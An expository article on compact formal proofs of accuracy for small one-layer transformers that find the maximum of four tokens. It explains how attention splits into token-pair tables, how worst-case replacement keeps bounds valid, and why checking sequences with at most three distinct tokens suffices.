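# Factoring transformer computation into low-order interactions to shorten proofs about all inputs

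## What must a proof about every input sequence check?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives a score to every possible output. Most large language models are transformers. People usually measure a transformer's performance by counting its mistakes on a sample of inputs, which doesn't show how it performs on other inputs. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a particular trained model reaches at least a stated level of performance over a whole set of inputs, including those outside the sample.

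When the vocabulary is finite and the length is fixed, you can always prove a claim about every input sequence by running the model on each one and recording the results. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so this soon becomes impractical. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the model works. If the computation splits into parts that each depend on only two or three tokens, the proof may only need to check combinations of two or three tokens, which are far fewer than the full sequences. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow.

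### A transformer with one layer

Their models are about as simple as transformers get. The vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 63, and every input is a sequence of four of them. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a row of 32 numbers that training has fixed, and adds a second row of 32 numbers that depends on the token's position. In symbols, write each token as a row $x_i$ of 64 numbers with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Then the vector at position $i$ is

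$$h_i = x_i E + P_i$$

where $E$ is the table of token embeddings and $P_i$ the embedding of position $i$.

These vectors are the starting content of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum that does no processing itself; each layer reads from it and adds its result back.

The one layer here is a single attention head, which moves information between positions. The model's answer comes from the last position only, so it is enough to follow what happens there. The head compares the last token's vector with the vector at every position $i$ and computes a score,

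$$a_i = h_{\text{last}}\, Q K^T h_i^T / \sqrt{32}$$

with $Q$ and $K$ two 32-by-32 matrices of weights. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, $w_i = e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a position whose score is one unit higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The head then takes the weighted average of the vectors $h_i V O$, where $V$ and $O$ are two more 32-by-32 matrices, and adds it to the stream at the last position. A final matrix $U$ converts the 32 numbers there into 64 logits, one score for each possible answer:

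$$\ell = \Big(h_{\text{last}} + \sum_i w_i\, h_i V O\Big)\, U$$

The model's answer is the token with the highest logit. The whole model has 8,320 weights, with no MLP layer (the block of neurons that follows attention in an ordinary transformer), no biases and no layer normalization. In the formula, each score $a_i$ depends only on the last token, one other token and their positions, so the model can be split into tables over pairs of tokens.

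### Finding the largest of four numbers

The task, max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. Gross gives the example input 40, 62, 3, 0 in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the early results. The model's logit for 62 is 32.6, compared with 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63. An answer is correct when the logit of the true maximum is higher than the logits of all 63 rival outputs, so $\ell_r - \ell_{\max}$ must be negative for every rival $r$. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ four-token sequences, so a complete check involves a little over a billion of these comparisons.

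Gross and colleagues trained 151 models that differ only in their random seed. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, in under an hour of processor time. Their mean accuracy over all inputs is 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. Even at that accuracy, an average model gives about 13,000 wrong answers. A theorem saying that the model is always right would be false, so a proof has to be about the fraction of inputs it gets right.

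Gross and colleagues chose a toy model because formal verification takes a lot of work, and people have verified very few large pieces of software of any kind. They wanted to know whether it is possible at all to reason formally about a trained transformer with less computation than brute force. They used sequences of four tokens, the greatest length at which brute force was still feasible, so they could compare every bound that took less computation with the exact value.

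### The theorem and its two parts

All of their theorems have the same form. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $t$ an input sequence and $l$ its correct label, both drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $f$ be a function that scores the model's output. The theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l, \mathcal{M}(t))] \ge b$$

or in words, the expected score is at least $b$. For max-of-K, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every sequence is equally likely. The left-hand side is then just the fraction of the 16,777,216 sequences that the model gets right.

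Rare, bad failures barely change average accuracy, yet they are presumably what worries someone who wants a proof instead of a test. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, raised this objection to proving average accuracy with Jason Gross in episode 40 (2025). Gross answered that the proofs divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst outcome within each case, and only then combine the cases according to their probabilities. The same argument therefore works with different probabilities, or for bounding the number of possible failures. However, the paper acknowledges that the bound may become poor if the new distribution puts its weight on regions where the proof used little computation.

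The proof itself has two parts. One is a computation $C$ that takes in a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a general argument $Q$ that this number is never too high, whatever the weights:

$$\text{for every model } \mathcal{M}',\quad C(\mathcal{M}') \le \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l, \mathcal{M}'(t))]$$

$Q$ and a record of every step of running $C$ on the trained model together prove the theorem, with $b = C(\mathcal{M})$.

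$Q$ covers all weights, so it must be valid even if the designer of $C$ is wrong about how a model works. The designer will have studied a trained model and formed a view, for instance that it attends mostly to the largest token and copies it. If that view is wrong for some model, $C$ returns a low number for that model, but the number is still a true bound. This generality is also why Gross and colleagues could run the same computations on all 151 models without writing a new argument for each.

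For brute force, $C$ runs the model on every sequence and returns the fraction it gets right. The two sides of the inequality are then equal by definition, so $Q$ is almost trivial. The published proof essentially uses only the fact that a number is at least as large as itself.

### Length and tightness

The length of a proof here means the work it takes to check. A list of the model's weights is already much longer than any sensible $Q$, so Gross and colleagues ignore $Q$ and measure the record of running $C$. They count its floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, and work out how the count grows with the vocabulary, the sequence length and the width of the model. If $C$ relies on a decomposition of a matrix, the count includes verifying that the decomposition is valid, but not the computation used to find it or the time a researcher spent studying the network.

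Tightness is the proven lower bound on accuracy divided by the true accuracy, $b/\bar{s}$. Accuracy cannot be negative, so $b = 0$ holds for any model without any computation, with tightness 0. Brute force runs the model on every sequence, which gives tightness 1 but takes the most compute. Proofs that run the model on only some sequences can reach any point on a straight line between these two. For example, running the model on half of all sequences, chosen from those it gets right, proves at least 50% accuracy with half the compute. Understanding the model is useful in a proof only if it gives a tighter bound than this line for the same compute.

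Improving on brute force becomes more important as sequences get longer, because each additional token multiplies the number of sequences to check by 64. Gross and colleagues estimate the computation brute force requires as follows.

| Tokens in the sequence | Number of sequences | Operations for brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $64^4 \approx 1.7 \times 10^7$ | about $2^{47}$ |
| 5 | $64^5 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$ | about $2^{54}$ |
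| 10 | $64^{10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | about $2^{86}$ |
| 20 | $64^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | about $2^{148}$ |

Gross told AXRP that the first row takes a minute or a minute and a half. The last would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. In the same interview, Gross likened the 20-token case to training GPT-4, which greatly understates the computation brute force would need. The shorter proofs cover 20-token sequences in under two minutes, but their bounds are somewhat looser. For the longer sequences, nobody can compute the true accuracy exactly, so a bound can only be compared with an estimate from sampling.

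### Worst-case replacement

A shorter proof has to leave something out without ever claiming too much. It can do this through worst-case replacement, which gives each untracked quantity the value that would most harm the claim. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they test whether a component matters by replacing its output with zero or its average and checking whether the model still performs well. They call this ablation, so Gross and colleagues call the worst-case version "pessimal ablation".

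A hypothetical model has four inputs and a single rival output. The rival's logit minus the correct logit is the sum of two parts, and the model is right when that sum is negative. To save work, the proof computes the first part exactly but uses only an upper bound of 3 for the second.

| Input | Tracked part | Untracked part | True sum | Sum with worst case (+3) | Proved correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
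| A | −6 | +1 | −5 | −3 | yes |
| B | −5 | +3 | −2 | −2 | yes |
| C | −2 | −1 | −3 | +1 | no |
| D | +1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | no |

The model gets three of the four inputs right, and the proof establishes this for two of them. So $b$ is 0.5, the true accuracy is 0.75 and the tightness is two thirds. The gap between $b$ and the true accuracy comes entirely from input C, which the model gets right, but by too small a margin for the proof to confirm it after the replacement.

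Replacing the untracked part with its average, 0.75, would have given the exact accuracy of three out of four, but only by luck. If the tracked part of B were −2 instead of −5, the true sum would be +1 and the model would get B wrong. The average-based sum would be −1.25, so B would still count as correct, and the resulting "bound" of 75% would exceed the true accuracy of 50%. The worst-case bound would drop to 25%, which is low but still valid.

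How much a replacement weakens the bound therefore depends on how much the untracked part can vary compared with the margin. On the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the correct answer's logit is 15.8 above the logit for 61, so a replacement that reduced this margin by five would still leave the correct answer ahead of 61. Replacing everything by its worst case gives the empty proof again, with its bound of 0.

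### What remains informal

A computer has not checked the whole argument. Gross explained on AXRP that $C$ is a function written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, while $Q$ is "currently on pen and paper". One could write both in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, and the tools for doing so have improved. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in the proof assistant Lean that can interpret the same definition of a network over exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, and it includes a formal definition of attention. Somebody still has to come up with the argument, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck in applying the approach to larger models.

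The other unresolved issue is arithmetic. $Q$ is about real numbers, but both the model and $C$ run in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds as it goes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a short example: $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in single precision and as 1 in double. Brute force mostly avoids this problem because it runs the floating-point model itself, so its count is right for any deployment that performs the same operations in the same order. Shorter proofs have the problem because they rearrange the model's formula using rules of algebra that hold only approximately in floating point.

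Gross and colleagues say that closing the gap would take a proof that rounding changes the output of $C$ by less than some $\varepsilon$, and another that it changes the model's accuracy by less than some $\varepsilon'$. The accuracy of the model as it runs is then at least $b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. They thought existing methods could supply both proofs and left the work for later. That may have been a little optimistic, because *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier attempts to run software verifiers on neural network code.

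*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines certificates that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. The certificates assume real arithmetic, so floating-point rounding can make them false. For three normally trained networks, a search at the standard size of change found no test image with a false certificate. Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point it magnified the rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude, and at least 24 of 9,549 certificates became false.

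The gap is probably tiny for the max-of-K models, because they resemble the untampered networks and a lead of 15.8 logits is far larger than rounding errors, which start around a millionth for numbers of this size. But $Q$ covers all possible weights, including some that behave like Murray's doctored network, so $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ must be calculated from the particular weights being checked. Murray derives a rounding bound of this type for feed-forward networks whose activation functions add no rounding of their own. The exponentials in softmax do add rounding, so the method does not apply to attention without changes.

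## How does one attention layer split into tables over token pairs?

The formula for the max-of-K models' logits, $\ell = (h_{\text{last}} + \sum_i w_i\, h_i V O)\, U$, follows the order in which the layers run. Multiplying it out gives an equivalent formula built mostly from tables over pairs of tokens. A proof can compute these tables once and reuse them for every sequence.

Elhage and colleagues brought this rewriting into interpretability research under the name "path expansion". They write the model as a product with one factor per layer, then expand it into a sum with one term per path from input to output. They note that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same structure while studying what self-attention networks can express. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits both Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) and Elhage's group for its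 rearrangement of the attention weights.

### Multiplying out the layers

The first step uses the fact that components add their outputs, so the final matrix $U$ acts on the last token's vector and the head's output separately:

$$\ell = h_{\text{last}}\, U + \sum_i w_i\, h_i V O U$$

The first term is the direct path, through which the last token affects the logits without passing through attention. In a language model, which predicts the next token of a text, this term can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. A layer with several heads would have one more sum for each extra head, because heads work in parallel and add their outputs.

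The second term contains the vectors $h_i V O U$, each with 64 entries, one per logit. Each vector depends only on token $i$ and its position. The other tokens in the sequence can change only how much weight it gets. These vectors come from the output-value circuit, the part of the head that determines how an attended token changes the logits.

The attention weights come from the scores $a_i = h_{\text{last}}\, Q K^T h_i^T / \sqrt{32}$. Each score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector when the other is held fixed. It depends only on the last token (the query), one attended token (the key), and their positions. The part of the layer that computes these scores is called the query-key circuit, and it determines how strongly one token attends to another. The model's answer comes only from the last position, so the last token is the only query that matters and a four-token sequence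 needs four scores. A language model that predicts at every position would need ten, because each position attends to itself and to all earlier ones.

Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, writes a one-layer model without position embeddings as exactly three tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, plus softmax. Papers define "QK circuit" slightly differently. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* uses the term for the product of the query and key weights alone. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also includes the token embeddings at both ends, as Elhage's group does, which turns the product into a table over tokens.

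### Separating tokens from positions

The max-of-K models do have position embeddings, and they add them to the token embeddings: $h_i = x_i E + P_i$. Anything linear in $h_i$ therefore splits into a token part and a position part. Gross and colleagues first move the average position embedding, $P_{\text{avg}}$, into the token part:

$$h_i = x_i \bar{E} + \hat{P}_i$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the embedding table $E$ with $P_{\text{avg}}$ added to every row, and $\hat{P}_i = P_i - P_{\text{avg}}$ is the rest of the position embedding. The query is always in the last position, so we can add that position's whole embedding to every row of $E$. Calling the resulting table $E_q$, we get $h_{\text{last}} = x_{\text{last}} E_q$.

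Substituting these into the formula produces five tables. Their names spell out the matrices in each product.

| Table | Product | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | $E_q Q K^T \bar{E}^T$ | 64 × 64 | Score that the last token gives to another token |
| EQKP | $E_q Q K^T \hat{P}^T$ | 64 × 4 | Adjustment to that score for the other token's position |
| EVOU | $\bar{E} V O U$ | 64 × 64 | Effect of an attended token on one logit |
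| PVOU | $\hat{P} V O U$ | 4 × 64 | Effect of an attended position on one logit |
| EU | $E_q U$ | 64 × 64 | Effect of the last token on one logit through the direct path |

Write $q$ for the last token, $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $r$ for an output token. The logit of $r$ is then

$$\ell_r = \text{EU}[q, r] + \sum_i w_i \big(\text{EVOU}[t_i, r] + \text{PVOU}[i, r]\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ are still the softmax of the scores, which are now

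$$a_i = \frac{\text{EQKE}[q, t_i] + \text{EQKP}[q, i]}{\sqrt{32}}$$

This is the same function as before, whatever the model's weights are. The five tables hold 12,800 numbers, more than the model's 8,320 weights, and computing them takes about 700,000 multiplications. Elhage and colleagues warn that running a transformer by multiplying its matrices together like this would be "horribly inefficient". A proof about all inputs is different because it can reuse the same tables for millions of sequences. But the tables grow with the square of the vocabulary size, so for a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single output-value table has around 2.5 billion entries.

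Moving the average position into the token tables doesn't change the model's output, but it can tighten later bounds. A proof may have to bound a token table and a position table separately, and their worst cases may occur at different rival outputs. Suppose that, relative to the correct answer, the position table adds +5 to rival A and −5 to rival B at every position, while the token table adds −6 to A and +4 to B. Both rivals end up 1 below the correct answer, but the separate worst cases, +5 and +4, add up to +9, so the proof fails. If the ±5 is moved into the token table first, both rivals have −1 there and 0 in the position table, so the worst cases add up to −1.

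Which tables involve positions depends on the model's design. In the language models that Elhage and colleagues studied, position embeddings affect only queries and keys, so there is no PVOU table. The split also requires the model to add its position embeddings, so it does not work with rotary embeddings, which are common in newer models.

### Three-token effects from pair tables

The interaction order of a term is the number of tokens it depends on, counting both inputs and outputs. EQKE, EVOU and EU all have order two. Each term in the attention sum multiplies a weight by an entry of EVOU, so it involves three tokens: the attended token, the last token and the output token. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a skip-trigram because the attended token can be some distance before the other two.

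In the max-of-K setting, a skip-trigram table that set a value independently for every combination of three tokens would have $64^3 = 262{,}144$ entries. The model instead has a score table and an output table, with 4,096 entries each. It represents a function of three tokens as roughly $f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$, where $a$ is the attended token, $b$ the last token and $c$ the output.

This restriction can cause mistakes in language models. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables of their one-layer models. But the restriction helps with proofs, because it leaves far fewer numbers to check.

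Adding up contributions from pair tables can still produce correct answers that depend on three tokens. Wong constructs a small example in which a head completes statements about where three people were born and where they live. The head attends equally to the person and the relation, and has the following output table:

| Attended token | Effect on "Malaysia" | Effect on "Singapore" |
|---|---|---|
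| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born in", the average of the two rows is 2 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore, so the model answers Malaysia. For "Astrid born in", the averages are 0 and 1, so it answers Singapore. It answers Malaysia for "Astrid lives in". The model gives the answer Wong intended for all six combinations. Astrid's row contains only zeros, even though the model gets both facts about Astrid right. So reading one row of a table may reveal little about what the model does, even when the rewriting is exact.

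### The denominator still involves every token

Softmax has two properties that matter for the proofs. One is that the attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average. The other is that the ratio of two weights,

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = e^{a_i - a_j}$$

depends only on the last token, the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$, and their positions. Changing a token elsewhere in the sequence leaves this ratio unchanged, unless it is the last token.

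The individual weights do change, however, because the denominator sums the exponentials of all the scores. In a toy model with three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, for example, token $t$ has a score of $t \ln 4$, so the exponentials of the scores are 1, 4 and 16. The model's output table has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so attending to a token raises only that token's logit. The model has no position terms and no direct path.

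On the input [2, 0, 1], the exponentials are 16, 1 and 4, which add up to 21. The weights are 16/21, 1/21 and 4/21, and multiplying them by 10 gives the logits. The model correctly answers 2. The table below also shows results for three other inputs.

| Input | Attention weights | Logit of 0 | Logit of 1 | Logit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 0, 1] | 16/21, 1/21, 4/21 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 7.62 |
| [2, 1, 1] | 16/24, 4/24, 4/24 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
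| [0, 0, 1] | 1/6, 1/6, 4/6 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0 |
| [0, 1, 1] | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 1.11 | 8.89 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in the middle token, which changes from 0 to 1. In both rows, the first token is 2 and gets four times the weight of the last token. But the logit of 2 falls from 7.62 to 6.67, because the middle token gets a larger share of the attention in the second row.

The size of the effect also depends on the rest of the sequence. Changing the middle token from 0 to 1 raises the logit of 1 by 1.43 when the first token is 2, and by 2.22 when the first token is 0. If each token made a fixed contribution to the logits, the two increases would be equal.

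This can decide whether the model is right. The denominator is the same for all logits, so whether the model answers 2 or 1 depends only on their summed exponentials. Each 2 contributes 16 and each 1 contributes 4. With one 2 and three 1s, the model correctly answers 2. With four 1s there is a tie, and with five the model wrongly answers 1. Each pair of tokens has the same table entries in all these cases, so checking pairs individually cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

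The tables reduce the computation needed to evaluate each sequence but not the number of sequences to check, so they aren't enough to complete the proof on their own.

Interpretability researchers can avoid this difficulty when they study a single input. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights frozen, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Wong similarly describes the output table and the direct path as linear operations, and the score table as more like a look-up table that supplies the weights. In a proof about all inputs, we can't freeze the weights at their values on one input.

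The proof could instead allow the attention weights to be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. This works well for PVOU because a weighted average can't be higher than its largest element. For any rival, the effect of the attended positions is therefore at most the largest effect of any single position, and the proof needs no other information about the input. But Gross and colleagues point out that doing the same for EVOU gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because the worst case puts all the attention on a wrong token, which the trained model never does. For EVOU, the proof has to use the attention scores to limit which weights can occur, then find the worst case among those.

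### What training adds

Everything so far, including the five tables and the exact formula, holds for any weights, even the random ones a model has before training. A random model has no particular tendency to output the largest token; that tendency comes from the values training puts in the tables. Gross and colleagues studied these values in one trained model and then measured the same features in all 151.

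| Table | True of any weights | Learned by the max-of-K models |
|---|---|---|
| EQKE | Depends on the last token and one attended token | Scores rise by about 1.24 per unit of the attended token and hardly depend on the last token |
| EQKP | Depends on the last token and one position | Entries average 0.31 after division by $\sqrt{32}$ |
| EVOU | Depends on one attended token and one output | Diagonal entries are on average 21.7 above the others |
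| PVOU | Depends on one position and one output | Negligible |
| EU | Depends on the last token and one output | Entries are about 2.5 in size |

The learned mechanism is simple. The head attends mostly to the largest token and copies it to the output.

The attention part comes from EQKE. Gross and colleagues analysed this table with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple products, each made from one column and one row. The singular values are the sizes of these products. Each 64-by-64 table is a product of matrices that passes through 32 dimensions, so the architecture guarantees that 32 simple products are enough. After training, a single product describes EQKE almost completely, because the first singular value is about 7,800 and the second is about 13.

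In that product, the column stands for the last token and the row for the attended token. The column's entries are nearly all equal, at about 0.124, which is why the last token has so little effect on the scores. The row's entries increase with the attended token. After division by $\sqrt{32}$, the score rises by an average of 1.24 when the attended token increases by one, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

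The preference for larger tokens grows quickly with the gap between them. For the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the average slope would give 62 several hundred billion times the weight of 40. Sequences are difficult when their largest tokens are close together. With one 62 and three 61s, the same slope gives the 62 only about 53% of the attention, and the 61s share the rest. If attending only to one of these numbers raised its logit by 10 more than the other's, the correct answer, 62, would lead by only about 0.7.

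The copying comes from EVOU. For most attended tokens, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, so attending to one of these tokens raises its own logit the most. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined closely, the diagonal entry usually exceeds every other entry in its row by at least 7. Elhage and colleagues also found copying in one-layer language models, where 10 of 12 heads copied to a significant degree by a summary measure based on eigenvalues.

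In a typical model, copying fails for the smallest tokens, up to about 6. This has little effect on accuracy because it matters mainly when every token in the sequence is that small. If the seven smallest tokens all fail, only $7^4 = 2{,}401$ of the nearly 17 million possible sequences consist entirely of such tokens. A training run would include about 55 of these sequences on average, so the model probably had little chance to learn them.

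The remaining tables matter much less. When Gross and colleagues set EQKP to zero, the models' mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so the order of the tokens has almost no effect on where the head attends. The direct path slightly favours large outputs whatever the last token is, which fits the training data, where large numbers are more often the maximum. It also slightly favours the last token itself.

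The general argument $Q$ can use only the architectural facts. The learned facts enter through the computation $C$, which uses the numbers in a particular model's tables. They also help the researcher decide what $C$ should track. Since the position terms are small in the trained models, a proof can replace them with their worst case and lose little accuracy.

It can't leave them out, even though setting EQKP to zero did no harm on average. Adjusting a score by 0.31 changes a ratio of attention weights by about 36%, which could reverse the answer when the largest tokens are close together.

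## Why is it enough to check sequences with at most three distinct tokens?

A proof that allows any attention weights that add up to 1 can only guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%, because it includes weightings that the model never produces. The model produces at most $64^4$ weightings, one for each input list. Gross and colleagues wanted a set that includes all of these, leaves out the most unrealistic ones, and has a worst case that takes little compute to find.

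The argument varies the tokens, which determine the attention weights. It keeps a sequence's largest and final tokens and replaces the others with whichever tokens make the model perform worst. In the worst case, the replaced positions always hold the same token, so a proof can check only sequences with at most three distinct tokens.

### Why mixing two tokens is never the worst case

Fix the largest token $m$, the final token $q$ and one rival output $r$. The model is right about this rival if $\ell_r - \ell_m$ is negative. Attending to a token $t$ pushes this difference towards

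$$v_t = \text{EVOU}[t, r] - \text{EVOU}[t, m]$$

where EVOU is the table of effects that attended tokens have on the logits. A positive $v_t$ helps the rival. Before softmax divides by the total, the weight of token $t$ at position $i$ is a product $A_t B_i$. The factor $A_t = e^{\text{EQKE}[q,t]/\sqrt{32}}$ comes from the token and $B_i = e^{\text{EQKP}[q,i]/\sqrt{32}}$ from the position. The attended tokens then contribute

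$$s = \frac{\sum_i v_{t_i} A_{t_i} B_i}{\sum_i A_{t_i} B_i}$$

to the difference.

Some positions hold neither the largest token nor the final one. Call these free, and suppose that two tokens, $x$ and $y$, share them. Let $F$ be the sum of $B_i$ over all the free positions, and $u$ the part of that sum that belongs to positions holding $x$. The positions holding $y$ have the rest, $F - u$, so

$$s(u) = \frac{C + v_x A_x u + v_y A_y (F - u)}{D + A_x u + A_y (F - u)}$$

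where $C$ and $D$ collect the terms for the other positions, which don't change. This is a ratio of two linear functions of $u$. For any such ratio, the derivative is

$$\frac{d}{du}\,\frac{p + p'u}{g + g'u} = \frac{p'g - pg'}{(g + g'u)^2}$$

The numerator of this fraction doesn't depend on $u$, and the denominator is positive because all the weights are positive. So $s$ either rises, falls, or stays constant over the whole range from $u = 0$ to $u = F$. Its highest value is therefore at one of the ends, where the free positions all hold $y$ or all hold $x$.

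In the toy model with tokens 0, 1 and 2, for example, the weights before division are 1, 4 and 16, and attending fully to a token raises only that token's logit, by 10. The lists below are for sequences with a single 2, in the final position, and 0s and 1s in the four free positions. Each entry is the rival's logit minus the logit of 2.

| List | Rival 0 | Rival 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | −6.00 | −8.00 |
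| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | −5.65 | −5.22 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | −5.38 | −3.08 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | −5.17 | −1.38 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | −5.00 | 0.00 |

Both columns rise from top to bottom. For rival 1, this is because each extra 1 supports it directly. The column for rival 0 also rises, even though the worst list for the model contains no 0s. The 1s don't support rival 0, but they draw more attention away from the 2 than the 0s did, and this outweighs the loss of the 0s' direct support. Finding the worst list therefore requires computing the whole ratio, because the token that most favours the rival may not produce it.

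Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax, and note that they use the word descriptively. A function whose highest value on any interval is at an endpoint is usually called quasiconvex. The function here isn't convex in the usual sense, because the steps in the last column shrink (2.78, 2.14, 1.70, 1.38), and a convex function's steps would not.

### From two tokens to any number

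If the free positions hold three or more distinct tokens, we can pick two of them and count the rest as part of $C$ and $D$. By the argument above, we can replace all copies of one of the two with the other without lowering $s$. Each replacement removes one distinct token, so we can repeat this until the free positions all hold the same token, which is one of the originals.

The result is a pure sequence, which contains only the largest token, the final token and copies of at most one other token. For the list 40, 62, 3, 0, the two pure sequences to check are 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0. If position affected the logits only through the attention weights, the model would get the original list right whenever it got both of these right.

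This argument is a shorter way to prove a result that Gross and colleagues prove in two steps. In Lemma 8, they use direct algebra to show that the score of a list with $x$ in one position and $y$ in another lies between the scores of the same list with $x$ in both positions and with $y$ in both. Those three lists correspond to three values of $u$, so the lemma follows from the ratio being monotone. In Theorem 7, they combine the lemma with a rule for ranking the other tokens by the harm their pure sequences do, and conclude that the top-ranked token gives the worst case. The algorithm doesn't need the ranking because it checks every candidate.

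The argument holds for any weights, as $Q$ requires. A random model would still receive a poor bound, because it would get most pure sequences wrong.

### Order and position

The tokens in a pure sequence can still appear in different orders. For example, with one 62, two 61s and a 0 at the end, the 62 can be in any of three places, and the position part of the attention scores gives each arrangement slightly different weights. The number of arrangements becomes a problem for longer lists, since there are 92,378 ways to place nine copies of a token among 19 positions.

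We can rule out most of them with the same ratio. Suppose the number of copies of the other token is fixed and the largest token fills the remaining non-final positions. Let $u$ be the sum of $B_i$ over the positions of the copies. Then $s$ is again a ratio of two linear functions of $u$, so it is highest when $u$ is as large or as small as possible. This means the copies occupy the positions with the largest $B_i$ or those with the smallest, so only two orders need checking for each number of copies, however long the list is.

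Theorem 4 of Gross and colleagues is more general because it covers lists with any mixture of tokens. Positions can be ranked by how much the head favours them. If a different token sits between two copies of the same token in this ranking, swapping it with one copy raises the score and swapping it with the other lowers it, unless a swap makes no difference. The orders with the highest and lowest scores therefore have equal tokens next to each other in the ranking.

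The attended position also affects the logits directly, through the table PVOU. These effects would invalidate the argument, because the numerator would depend on which positions hold $x$ and not only on their total weight. Theorem 6 avoids this by replacing the effects with the largest effect of any single position, whatever the list is. The bound in effect treats the head as using one set of attention weights for the tokens and putting all its attention on a single position for PVOU. No real input produces this combination, but the bound is still valid.

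The direct path, EU, depends only on the final token and the output, so it needs no theorem. Altogether, for any list and any rival,

$$\ell_r - \ell_m \le \big(\text{EU}[q,r] - \text{EU}[q,m]\big) + \max_i \big(\text{PVOU}[i,r] - \text{PVOU}[i,m]\big) + \max_{\text{pure}} s$$

where the last maximum is over the pure sequences made from the list's own tokens, in either of the two orders. If the right-hand side is negative for every rival, the model gets the list right.

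### Counting lists with safe tokens

Gross told Filan that the search for a proof began with a target length, such as at most cubic in the size of the vocabulary. A proof of that length can split the inputs by three tokens at a time. It could distinguish cases by the largest token, the final token and either one other token or the rival, but not by all four. Different largest tokens always counted as different cases, because the model receives each number as a separate symbol and nothing in its design makes 61 similar to 62.

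The algorithm loops over the largest token $m$, the final token $q$ and the number $c$ of free positions. For each combination, it tries every token $t'$ below $m$, puts copies of it in all $c$ free positions, and computes the bound for both orders. If the bound is negative, $t'$ is safe for that combination. The model is then certain to be right on any list whose free positions hold only safe tokens, even if the tokens are all different, because the bound is negative for each of the list's pure sequences.

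The algorithm can count such lists without enumerating them. If $n$ tokens are safe, there are $\binom{3}{c}$ ways to choose the $c$ free positions in a four-token list and $n^c$ ways to fill them. For example, suppose the largest token is 62, the final token is 10, there are two free positions, and every token is safe except 60 and 61. Then 60 of the 62 candidates are safe, so after checking 62 cases, the algorithm adds $3 \times 60^2 = 10{,}800$ lists to its total, out of the $3 \times 62^2 = 11{,}532$ that fit this description.

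When there are no free positions, there is only one list to check. When the final token is smaller than the largest one, at least one of the other three positions must hold the largest, so at most two positions are free. The totals for a given largest token $m$ are as follows.

| Final token | Free positions | Cases to check | Lists they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 0 | $1$ | $1$ |
| $m$ | 1, 2 or 3 | $3m$ | $3m + 3m^2 + m^3$ |
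| below $m$ | 0 | $m$ | $m$ |
| below $m$ | 1 or 2 | $2m^2$ | $3m^2 + 3m^3$ |

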